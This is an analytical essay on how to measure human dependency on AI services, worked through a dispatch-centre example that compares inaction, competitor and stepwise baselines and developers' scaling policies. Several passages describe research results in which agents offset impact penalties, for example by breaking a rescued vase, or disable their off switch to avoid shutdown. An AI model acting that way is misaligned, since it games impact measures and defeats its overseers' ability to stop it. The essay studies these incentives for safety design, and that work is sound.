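The best defence of the inaction baseline is that the loss is real and people should be able to see it. If the AI service stops after five years, the centre will handle 67.2 fewer calls an hour than if it had never used AI. The call records show the benefits every day, but nothing shows the lost skill until the AI stops. The losses also fall on different people from the gains. Someone whose heart stops the week after the AI is withdrawn is not helped by the fast answers that other callers received three years earlier.

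This is a strong argument for measuring the loss and publishing it, but a weaker one for a fixed limit, which ignores the benefit and the chance of withdrawal. In the earlier net-benefit table, the centre gains 40 units from two years of service (a unit is one call an hour for a year). If the system is then withdrawn, the centre loses 84 units while it retrains its staff. With a 5% chance of withdrawal, the expected loss is 4.2 units, so the centre comes out nearly 36 units ahead, or about 314,000 calls. The limit forbids the second year whether the chance of withdrawal is 5% or 95%.

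Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat the same problem as an investment decision. In their model, a firm's AI outperforms its workers when it works, but it sometimes fails. Keeping workers involved lowers current output but preserves their skills. If workers can't leave for a rival, their involvement is worth the lost output only as a fallback, so its value depends on how often the AI fails, which a limit on dependency cost doesn't take into account.

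One way to bring the benefit in is to replace the limit with a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer this for side effects in general, because a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid making an omelette, however much somebody wanted one. Applied to the dispatch centre, each year of service would score the 20 calls an hour gained minus β times the dependency cost at the end of the year:

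- If β is 0.5, the score is 10 in the first year, 2 in the second and −4.4 in the third, so the service passes for two years.
- If β is 0.25, it passes for seven years.
- If β is 0.2, it passes for ever. The cost can never exceed 100, so the penalty can never exceed the 20 calls gained.

In the last case, the service would pass even when the staff could barely handle a call. Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of jump. As a designer gradually lowers the weight on impact, the system may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with little or no safe range in between. A penalty accounts for the benefit, but it no longer guarantees callers a minimum level of service after withdrawal.

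### Offsetting

A system can stay close to the inaction baseline by changing little, or by changing something and then changing it back. The second is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate it with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent gets a reward for doing so. Because the vase breaks in the inaction world, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step after the rescue. It can collect the reward, then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

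A thesis on the same family of methods, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the same incentive in an agent that rescues a vase and then disposes of it.

Whether offsetting happens depends partly on how one measures deviation. In the experiments, every measure that counted all differences from the baseline, good or bad, led to offsetting. Some measures that counted only lost options avoided it. These measures ignored how long it would take to recover an option, and since the agent could always put the vase back, rescuing it incurred no penalty.

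Dependency cost is one-sided in the same way, because it counts only shortfalls. Handling 120 calls an hour instead of 100 doesn't count against the service. But one-sided measures did badly in another of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, two measures led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, and to leave it alone when they counted every difference. These are tiny simulated worlds, so the result is only a warning, but it is relevant because switching a service off is one form of withdrawal.

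Many existing measures of side effects are limited as measures of dependency because they count what the agent itself could still achieve. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls these measures indexical. If staff lose their skills while a dispatch AI continues to answer calls, such a measure could miss the loss entirely. A specification for dependency can use the baseline from this research, but it has to measure what people could do without the agent.

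Offsetting is still a concern even though a verifier does not reward anyone, because developers will train or select systems to pass its check. At the dispatch centre, the obvious way to keep measured dependency low is to hand calls back to the staff, which can be harmful or useful.

Reversing the system's effects is harmful when it removes the benefit of the service. Suppose the centre pays the supplier a bonus once the system has handled 120 calls an hour for a month. The system could earn the bonus and then return every call to the staff. A month of use would have reduced the staff's capacity by only about 2 calls an hour, so the dependency cost would stay close to zero, but the centre would have paid for a service it no longer gets.

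After long use the result would be much worse. Handing everything back after five years would leave the centre at 32.8 calls an hour on the first day, the same rate as withdrawal. Naiff and Goel note more generally that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that rely on it. For example, a neighbouring dispatch centre might have closed because this one had spare capacity.

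Useful offsetting returns only enough work to keep staff in practice. If one unaided day a week, starting in the second year, were enough to keep their capacity at 80, the centre would average about 114 calls an hour over the week instead of 120, and its dependency cost would stay at 20, within the limit. Planned drills would serve a similar purpose.

In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use the purpose of the task to decide which effects an agent should undo. The agent shouldn't undo effects that are part of its objective, such as the rescue of the vase, but it often should undo other effects, for example by closing a door it had to open on its way out. At the dispatch centre, the extra calls are the objective and the loss of skill is a by-product. Handing a call back affects both, so the verifier can't tell good offsetting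 from bad by looking at a single action.

### Rewarding the lasting result

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose keeping the inaction baseline, permitting offsetting, and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. Instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, the agent would get a reward in every state where the vase is intact, so putting it back on the belt would forfeit future rewards. They argue that this is a reasonable demand on designers, who can't list everything a system should avoid but should at least be able to describe what they want it to achieve.

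For the dispatch centre, this would mean replacing the one-off bonus with a reward for every hour of good service. The system would lose that reward if it handed all its calls back, but would lose only a little of it if it gave staff a day of practice each week.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A state can satisfy the task and still contain harmful side effects. If the reward is high enough to stop the agent undoing its work, it may also be high enough to make the agent ignore those effects.
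- Many tasks have no final state in which they are complete, and earn rewards bit by bit instead.
- An agent that goes on earning rewards after it has finished the task has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

The first objection applies directly to dispatch. If the supplier earns enough per hour to keep the system from handing back all its calls, giving staff even one day of practice may no longer be worthwhile. The second seems less serious here because, although dispatch is never finished, hourly payment suits a continuous service and gives a similar incentive.

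The third is the most troubling for dependency. Someone paid for every hour of service benefits when the service is hard to end, and can make it harder to end by letting the staff's skills decay. Lasting rewards could therefore protect the benefit while encouraging lock-in. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline that allows desirable offsetting and prevents the undesirable kind.

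### When the world without the system gets worse

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI does nothing from the start, the car probably crashes, so even poor driving compares well with that baseline. The same problem arises more slowly with dependency.

Suppose experienced dispatchers are retiring and few people want to replace them. The world model forecasts that without AI the centre would lose 15% of its capacity every year. With the AI it loses 20% a year in total, as before. In calls an hour:

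| Years of use | Baseline output | Fallback capacity | Dependency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 2 | 72.3 | 64 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 32.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 10.7 | 9.0 |

The cost stays well below the limit of 25 and starts to fall after about five years, so the service passes indefinitely. After ten years the centre handles 120 calls an hour with the AI and could handle 10.7 without it, so its managers could hardly end the contract. The service would pass verification with a sound proof even though the centre is locked in.

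The verifier is right about the causes, since most of this decline would have happened anyway. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues explains that the baseline exists to filter out bad outcomes the agent did not cause. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that each baseline makes an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designer's real goal. The inaction baseline relies on processes already under way when the agent arrives, and here those processes are emptying the control room.

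Small differences in the forecast can also decide the result. If the centre would have lost 10% of its capacity a year without AI, the cost exceeds 25 in the fifth year and the service fails. At 11% a year, the cost peaks at about 23.5 and the service passes permanently. Nobody can forecast staffing that precisely over five years, and the forecast grows more uncertain with time because nobody can observe the world without AI. If the supplier provides the forecast, it also has an incentive to make it pessimistic.

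A long forecast of decline may also leave out how people would react to it. Without AI, a centre that had fallen from 100 calls an hour to 72 would be missing emergencies, and its funders would probably raise pay or open a training school. With AI, the centre still handles 120 and nobody sees a reason to act. If those measures would have brought capacity back to 90 by the fifth year, the dependency cost then is 57.2 instead of 11.6. A world model that extends the retirement trend in a straight line would leave out this effect of the AI.

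Measuring the loss as a share of the baseline would help a little. Marklund and colleagues judge how catastrophic an outcome is by where its value falls between the baseline and a much lower reference point, the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. If the lower point for the dispatch centre is zero calls an hour, the AI has removed 6% of baseline capacity after one year, 26% after five and 45% after ten. The share keeps rising while the loss in calls shrinks. But the share still depends on the forecast. Against a steady baseline of 100, it would be 67% after five years.

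Retirement is one reason to forecast that staff would lose their skills even without this particular system. Another is that the centre would have bought a similar one from another supplier.

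## Comparing with a world where competitors deploy similar systems

The competitor baseline, in which competitors deploy similar systems but this one is not deployed, makes most sense when users would come to depend on a similar system anyway. Suppose the dispatch centre had equivalent AI offers from two suppliers. If the first had refused the contract, the second would have started on the same day and the staff would have lost the same skill. In either case, after five years they could handle 32.8 calls an hour without AI. Since refusing would have protected nobody, the first supplier's system adds no dependency relative to this baseline.

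The inaction baseline already excludes retirements that would have happened anyway, because the system did not cause them. A supplier can fairly ask why skill loss that a rival would have caused should be treated differently. If the second supplier's service handled only 110 calls an hour and eroded skill just as fast, a verifier that blocked the first supplier would leave callers with a poorer service and the same dependency.

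A verifier cannot forbid dispatchers to retire, but it may be able to block a rival's product, which may need approval under the same specification. A developer deciding alone has to take its rivals' plans as given. A regulator whose approval every supplier needs does not have to, and it gives up some of its control if it treats each supplier as unavoidable when judging the others.

### What the specification has to state

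"Similar systems" is too vague for a calculation. The specification has to settle four points:

- Which competitors would have supplied the centre. Records of who bid for the contract are better evidence than a supplier's own account of the market.
- When they would have deployed.
- How similar their systems are, including how much work they take over and how quickly staff lose skill.
- Whether the failure that stops this system would stop theirs too.

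*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports estimates by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, of how far apart developers of the most advanced AI models are. He says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a rival dispatch service trailed by three months and one failure stopped both, the loss attributed to the first supplier after five years would be about 1.9 calls an hour, or 8.2 if the rival trailed by 12 months. A dispatch product also needs contracts, installation and testing, so the gap between products may be longer than the gap between models.

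Shared failure is harder to establish. Two products with different names can share an underlying model, a data centre or third-party software. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing third-party software with its own. Amodei says the more than 18,000 security problems his company found and fixed internally were representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. Both reports are reasons not to assume that two suppliers' failures are independent, though neither shows that the suppliers would fail on the same day.

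The answer also depends on the kind of withdrawal. A bankruptcy usually stops one supplier. A regulator might suspend one product because of its own defects, or every product built on a particular model. A specification that uses the same answer for all these cases will be wrong for some of them.

### The dispatch centre with one rival

Suppose a competitor would have deployed the same kind of service one year later, and a single failure would stop both services. In the comparison world, the staff work alone for a year and then lose 20% of their capacity in each of the next four years. Baseline output after five years is 41.0 calls an hour. Actual fallback capacity is 32.8, so the added loss is 8.2 calls an hour.

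This figure reflects only the first supplier's head start, and it shrinks with time. It is 20 after one year, 16 after two and 2.7 after ten, when the staff could handle only 10.7 calls an hour. With a limit of 25, the service passes every year, and the margin widens as lock-in deepens.

Whether the service passes depends on when the rival would have launched. The cost peaks on the day the rival would have arrived. With a two-year delay, it peaks at 36 and the service fails. A supplier passes permanently if it can show that a rival would have arrived in less than about 15 months, which is also how long the service stays within the limit under the inaction baseline.

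A different assumption is that this system drove the competitor out of the market, and that the competitor's service would have survived the failure. The centre would then still be handling 120 calls an hour in the comparison world. The dependency cost after five years is 87.2, which is 20 more than under the inaction baseline. The staff's lost skill accounts for 67.2, and the other 20 is the extra output that the competitor would still be providing. The cost jumps from 20 to 40 on the day the competitor would have arrived, and the service fails at once.

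In practice some failures would stop both services and others only one. Let *r* be the share of withdrawals that would also have stopped the competitor. The average cost after five years is

*r* × 8.2 + (1 − *r*) × 87.2.

The average cost equals the inaction baseline's 67.2 when *r* is about 25% and is within the limit when *r* is above about 79%. But the average is a poor test, because when *r* is 80% it is only 24, while one withdrawal in five still costs 87.2. A specification that returned the probability of exceeding the limit would give 20% in this case.

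### Real and imaginary competitors

The table shows the cost after five years of exactly the same service, measured against different competitors. All figures are in calls an hour.

| Competitor in the comparison world | Does its service survive the failure? | Baseline output | Dependency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the same day, same skill loss | No | 32.8 | 0 |
| Starts a year later, same skill loss | No | 41.0 | 8.2 |
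| Starts a year later, skill loss of 40% a year | No | 13.0 | −19.8 |
| Starts a year later, weekly practice keeps staff at 80 | No | 80 | 47.2 |
| Starts a year later, same skill loss | Yes | 120 | 87.2 |
| None (the inaction baseline) | – | 100 | 67.2 |

The service looks protective compared with a careless competitor, because the staff are nearly 20 calls better off than they would have been, but it looks hazardous compared with a competitor that preserves skill.

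A service that passes under the inaction baseline can still fail when compared with a competitor's. After one year of AI use, the staff can handle 80 calls alone, 20 fewer than in a world without AI, and the service passes with that loss. If a rival's software would also have coached the staff, so that they could handle 110 calls alone, the loss relative to that rival is 30, and the service fails. Almost any ordinary product would fail when compared with a good enough hypothetical one.

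If no competitor sells a similar system, the comparison uses a normative baseline. Regulators may have good reasons to set one, but the specification should say that it is normative and not present it as a market forecast.

Showing that staying out would have protected nobody also doesn't establish that every way of deploying is equally good. The supplier could have deployed with one unaided day a week, which would have left the staff at 80 whatever the rival planned to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more generally about AI risk that when many actors can build powerful AI, the way they build it matters enormously. A verifier can take a competitor's arrival as given and still ask whether the supplier had a safer way to deploy.

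### Two certificates of zero

An outcome is overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Suppose developers A and B both deploy at the dispatch centre, either system alone would have eroded the same skill, and one failure stops both. If only one of them had deployed, the staff would still be at 32.8. Each developer can therefore certify that its own system added no loss, even though the two systems together account for a loss of 67.2 from the 100 the staff would have had with neither.

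Both proofs are correct, but each compares the actual world with one where the other developer remains, and neither covers the world without both developers. The same holds with more developers, so ten could each have a valid certificate of zero dependency.

The forecasts behind these certificates can also be self-fulfilling. A and B each pass because each one's world model predicts that the other will deploy. Both then deploy, which makes both predictions accurate. Under the inaction baseline, both services would have failed in their second year.

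Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died even without the bombing, so the bombing fails the "but-for" test, which counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Yet the natural judgement is that the drone harmed them.

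Jonathan Glover described a similar case in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), in which 100 bandits rob 100 villagers of their lunch. Each villager has a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. The dispatch case is harder, because each bean a bandit leaves behind gives a villager more to eat, whereas removing one of the two AI services restores no skill.

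Derek Parfit discusses the harder kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, so it seems that neither harmed him. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limits blame to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which at the dispatch centre is A and B.

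Joseph Halpern's mathematical definition of causation, which Beckers and colleagues use, leads to a similar answer. If A and B have both deployed, the two deployments together are a cause of the loss, and each alone is only "part of a cause". A cause must also contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes the firm that sold the centre its telephones.

The result is different if one supplier arrived first and kept the other out. The modeller can then hold fixed the fact that the rival never deployed. The staff would then have stayed at 100 without this supplier, so its deployment is a cause of the full loss of 67.2. The rival matters only for the extra condition that Beckers and colleagues set for strict harm, which is that the person would not in fact have been even worse off otherwise. With a default utility above 32.8, deployment would be a strict harm if the rival would have left the staff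 at 41.0, but a harm and not a strict one if the rival would have left them at 13.0. Beckers and colleagues accept that someone in the second position could sensibly claim to have been justified.

These definitions concern harm that has already occurred. Applied to verification, they suggest that a verifier should remove several developers' systems from the world model at once, as well as one at a time, because a check that varies only A's policy cannot detect a loss that A and B cause together.

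### Dividing the loss

Once a verifier has found the joint loss, someone may want to know how much of it to attribute to each developer. One way to calculate this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It is the average amount a participant adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join.

Two developers can arrive in two orders. If A arrives first, A adds a loss of 67.2 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, the figures swap. Averaging over both orders gives each developer a share of 33.6. The shares are unequal if B actually arrived a year after A. B alone would then have caused a loss of 59.0 by the end of the fifth year, and the same method gives A 37.7 and B 29.5. In both cases the shares sum to 67.2, so the two certificates together account for the whole loss.

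Dividing the loss equally among developers solves the accounting problem, but it makes a poor test for approval. Suppose the limit is 25 and two developers each have a share of 33.6, so both fail. If a third equivalent developer enters, each share falls to 22.4 and all three pass, although the centre's total loss is still 67.2. A single supplier could get the same result by selling its service through three companies. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total loss.

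The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. The centre's managers chose to buy the services, and without that choice there would have been no loss. If the calculation includes the centre, its share is 44.8 and each developer's falls to 11.2. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the centre should be included. Managers who knew what the service would do to their staff seem partly responsible, but a specification for AI systems probably shouldn't let developers pass because their customers were careless.

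Parfit raised another objection to shares of this kind. In his example, it takes four people to lift 100 trapped miners to safety, and five are available. If one of the five joins the lift, her share is 25 lives. If she goes elsewhere, she can save ten other people on her own. If she compares shares, she should join the lift. But the other four will save the miners without her, so 110 people live if she goes elsewhere.

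The same thing happens at the dispatch centre. If A withdraws before deployment, its share drops from 33.6 to zero, B's rises to 67.2, and the staff still lose the same amount of skill. A's share therefore does not measure the effect of A's decision. It could still help a court or an insurer divide the bill for retraining after a withdrawal.

### Depending on a supplier and depending on AI

In the actual world, competitors can take over when a supplier fails. Dependency on one supplier is therefore the shortfall when that supplier stops and the others carry on, while dependency on AI as such is the shortfall when every AI service stops. Competition usually reduces dependency on any one supplier, but it may deepen dependency on AI as such.

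The table gives the centre's output on the first day after withdrawal, following five years of AI use, in calls an hour.

| Arrangement | One supplier stops | All AI services stop |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no unaided practice | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Two suppliers, each able to take every call, no unaided practice | 120 | 32.8 |
| One supplier, one unaided day a week | 80 | 80 |

A second supplier removes the problem entirely when only one fails. It doesn't improve the staff's own skill, and may reduce it if managers decide that two suppliers are enough insurance and cancel the weekly practice. The centre then moves from the third row to the second. On average it gains from this change if fewer than about 46% of its supplier's failures also stop the other supplier. When both fail, it handles 32.8 calls an hour instead of the 80 it would handle with practice.

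The second row also assumes that the other supplier has spare capacity. If one company serves 40 dispatch centres and fails, all 40 may turn to the same rival at once. A verifier that checks each centre separately could count the same spare capacity 40 times.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Ammann, who wrote the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis, argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition pushes whole economies towards dependency on AI in general. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand over control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also expect decision-makers who resist this pressure to be replaced eventually by people who don't. Human expertise takes years to build and can't be copied directly, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employing people also brings taxes and labour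 regulations that have few equivalents for AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe anticipatory disinvestment, which begins before any AI system arrives. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes the switch to AI more likely and more necessary. This would lower the competitor baseline further. Suppose that in the comparison world the centre stopped training recruits a year before the rival arrived, because it expected AI, and lost 10% of its capacity that year. Baseline output after five years would fall from 41.0 to 36.9, and the loss attributed to the first supplier would fall from 8.2 to 4.1.

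This argument is conceptual, and the paper's account of these incentives includes no measured rates of skill loss. The argument may also apply less strongly to public services. A dispatch centre doesn't compete for callers, so the pressure on it would come mainly from funders who compare its costs with those of other centres.

If the argument is right, it supports the main premise of the competitor baseline, since users probably would come to depend on somebody's AI. It also exposes the baseline's weakness. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined result of many decisions that each look reasonable given what everyone else is doing. A verifier that judges one developer at a time, taking the others' conduct as given, would approve every one of those decisions.

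### What developers' frameworks say about competitors

AI developers already use comparisons with competitors to assess catastrophic risk, but not dependency. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. One of its thresholds covers sabotage by AI systems that are "highly relied on", but none covers what people could still do if a service stopped.

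According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now describes the situation as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

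The current policy therefore allows Anthropic to use a competitor baseline. In what it calls marginal risk analysis, Anthropic can argue that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When industry-wide risk is high and this argument forms part of the case for going ahead, Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is small. A dispatch supplier following the same practice would have to publish the loss of 67.2 beside its added cost of 8.2.

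An appendix contains promises by Anthropic that depend on competitors' conduct. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

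"Highly capable" is a threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a November 10 filing, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing did not name the models or give dates, so it is unclear whether the promises are now binding. Zinner adds that Anthropic's redactions prevented the nonprofit evaluator METR from sharing some of the forecasts. Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders would face the same obstacle in checking any competitor baseline based on several companies' confidential plans.

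In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and cited competition as the reason. Amodei still uses competition as an argument against stopping altogether. In his November essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also announced in the essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so a developer can accept the argument about competitors and still slow down on its own.

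The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it did not address dependency. OpenAI may have revised the clause since. Requiring a confirmed release would still be useful when measuring dependency, because it would exclude competing systems that exist only in a supplier's forecast.

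Anthropic's policy also contains a baseline that stays the same when competitors release stronger models. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A similar rule for the dispatch centre would measure every supplier against the staff's capacity before the first AI service arrived, so A and B would each have to report a loss of 67.2.

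## Comparing each step with stopping now

Managers of a centre that has used AI for five years can only decide whether to run the service for another year. They can't return to the time before the first AI service, even though the staff's capacity then is a stable yardstick. The stepwise baseline fits their decision because it compares what happens with a world in which the system did everything it actually did until now, then does nothing at the present step.

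*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting, such as breaking a vase after collecting the reward for rescuing it. This baseline counts the rescue once, at the step when the agent takes the vase off the belt. From then on, the comparison world also contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase experiment, the agent avoided offsetting with this baseline under every measure of deviation tested.

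Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* as

Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could do at goal *i* from then on. The penalty adds up the changes in *Qᵢ* over a set of goals that can be random. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Measuring dependency requires replacing *Qᵢ* with the staff's fallback capacity.

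### What the baseline gets right

The comparison starts from current conditions and excludes changes that would have happened anyway. At the centre whose dispatchers are retiring, the loss attributed to the AI in the first year is only 5 calls an hour, because most of that year's decline would have happened without it.

A small forecasting error also matters less. Under the inaction baseline, whether this service ever failed depended on whether the centre would have lost 10% or 11% of its capacity a year without AI. Under the stepwise baseline, that difference changes the first year's measured dependency from 10 to 9, and later years' by less. Modellers need to forecast only one year without the system, starting from a capacity that the centre could measure in a drill.

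The baseline also allows most established tools to stay in use. Suppose clerks can now check only 50 invoices an hour by hand. Even if another year with calculators removed a tenth of that skill, they would lose 5 invoices an hour, so they may keep the calculators. The skill they lost in earlier years is gone whether or not they keep them, so it should not affect the decision about next year.

Turner and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline relies on processes, including other people's responses, that keep readjusting to what the agent does and bring the world closer to what the designer wants. That assumption is doubtful for dependency, because people's responses can cause it, as when dispatchers stop practising because the AI service is good.

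### Five approvals and a loss of 67.2

The table compares running the dispatch service for another year with pausing it for that year. All figures are in calls an hour.

| Year of service | Output if the service stops at the start of the year | Output gained by continuing | Fallback capacity lost by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 56 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 68.8 | 10.2 |
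| 5 | 41.0 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 32.8 | 87.2 | 6.6 |

With a limit of 25, the verifier approves every year, even though the losses from the first five years add up to 67.2, the whole loss under the inaction baseline. Each approval is correct for its own year, but no check covers the total unless the specification also sets a cumulative limit.

The case for continuing grows stronger every year. In the first year, the centre gains 20 calls an hour and loses 20 in fallback capacity, while in the sixth it gains 87.2 and loses 6.6. A manager who weighed only these two figures would become more confident in continuing each year, largely because earlier years of service had reduced the capacity the centre would fall back on if it stopped.

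A stricter limit doesn't solve this. With a limit of 15, the service fails in its first year, when staff would lose the capacity to handle 20 calls an hour, and in its second, when they would lose 16, but it passes from the third year on. Suppose a regulator introduces this limit today. A centre that has never used AI, whose staff can handle 100 calls an hour, may not start using it. A centre that has used AI for two years, whose staff most need protection because they can now handle only 64, may continue until they can handle almost none.

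If the loss were measured as a share of current capacity, it would be 20% every year. The service would pass every year or fail every year, depending on the limit, and if it passed, the losses would still accumulate.

Whether a service passes also depends on the length of the step. If the verifier checks monthly, the loss from the first month is about 1.8 calls an hour and the loss from each later month is smaller, so even a limit of 15 per step would never block the service. If the verifier checks only when a two-year contract comes up for renewal, the loss from the first contract is 36, which fails a limit of 25, but the loss from a renewal after those two years would be 23.0, which passes. A specification therefore has to fix the step along with the limit. Otherwise a supplier could pass by asking for more frequent checks, which would look like a safety measure.

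### Projecting both worlds forward

Comparing two worlds immediately after an action can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still intact in both worlds. By the time it hits the ground, the vase has been falling in the comparison world too, so it breaks in both and the break doesn't count.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The modeller simulates the world from the state after the action and from the state after doing nothing, then compares the results. The agent stays inactive in both simulations. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies to the act of dropping it.

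Turner and colleagues give an example of how much a one-step comparison can miss. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Under one of the goals used to measure impact, the agent earns a point for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured difference is only 1 point, although the agent would lose all 250 by accepting shutdown. In their experiments, the agent that used this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

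The result in the example depends on whether "doing nothing" means a pause or a permanent stop, and the same ambiguity applies to the dispatch centre. The yearly figures in the table assume a one-year pause, during which staff keep their skill but get no retraining. If stopping means ending the service, retraining starts at once and can add 10 calls an hour by the end of the year. The second year's figure then rises from 16 to 26, because the staff would have reached 90 calls an hour instead of falling to 64. With a limit of 25, the service passes in its first year, fails in its second and would pass again in its third, at 22.8.

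A rollout must also cover the right time steps. Turner and colleagues compare the two projections at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues criticise this because it leaves out any effect that appears after that step. Their version compares all later steps and weights the one *k* steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so nearer effects count for more.

At the dispatch centre, projecting the whole recovery reverses the trend in the yearly losses. Suppose the service ends for good at the end of the year in both worlds, and the staff then retrain. The first year of service opens a gap of 20 calls an hour, which falls to 10 in the second year of recovery and then closes. The total loss is 30 units, where a unit is one call an hour for a year. The fifth year of service opens a gap of 8.2, but the staff start so far behind that the gap stays at 8.2 for six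 years and is still 7.2 in the seventh. The total loss is about 56 units, nearly twice that of the first year, even though the gap on the first day after withdrawal is less than half as large.

Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout assumes the agent will never act again, so the agent can't plan to finish what it has started, such as landing after a jump. They suggest projecting the agent's actual policy instead. If a dispatch service runs at full capacity this year and plans to coach the staff next year, their method would give it credit now for the coaching. But a system that is withdrawn can't carry out its plans, so a verifier concerned with dependency should keep the inaction rollout and count the coaching only after it has taken place.

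### Effects already under way

Rollouts assign a delayed effect to the action that starts it, so they give the agent no reason to stop that effect later. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. It must open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout includes the broken vase, and the agent incurs the penalty. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because once it is outside, the vase would break by default.

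The problem is more dangerous for a car approaching a red light. The car has to accelerate to reach its destination. It then travels at a steady speed, so doing nothing would take it through the light and into a pedestrian. The car is penalized for this predicted collision when it accelerates, even if it later brakes. Once it is moving, the collision is the default, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking changes what would have happened and may add one. The inaction baseline gives the right incentive here, because in its comparison world the car never sets off and the pedestrian is unhurt.

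Offsetting would be useful in both examples, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset as well as the incentive to break a rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start.

This problem affects ordinary skill loss at the dispatch centre less, because each further year of service is a new action that causes its own loss of skill. A weekly practice day would reduce that loss. The problem arises when the service starts a decline that would continue even if the service stopped. For example, if the centre closes its training school when it signs the contract, the closure alone removes 10% of capacity a year.

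At the start of the second year, the staff can handle 80 calls an hour. After another year of AI service, they can handle only 64. If the AI stops instead, they still fall to 72, because the school remains closed. The loss attributed to the second year is therefore 8 calls an hour instead of 16, since the other 8 would be lost even if the AI stopped. Every later year's loss is halved in the same way.

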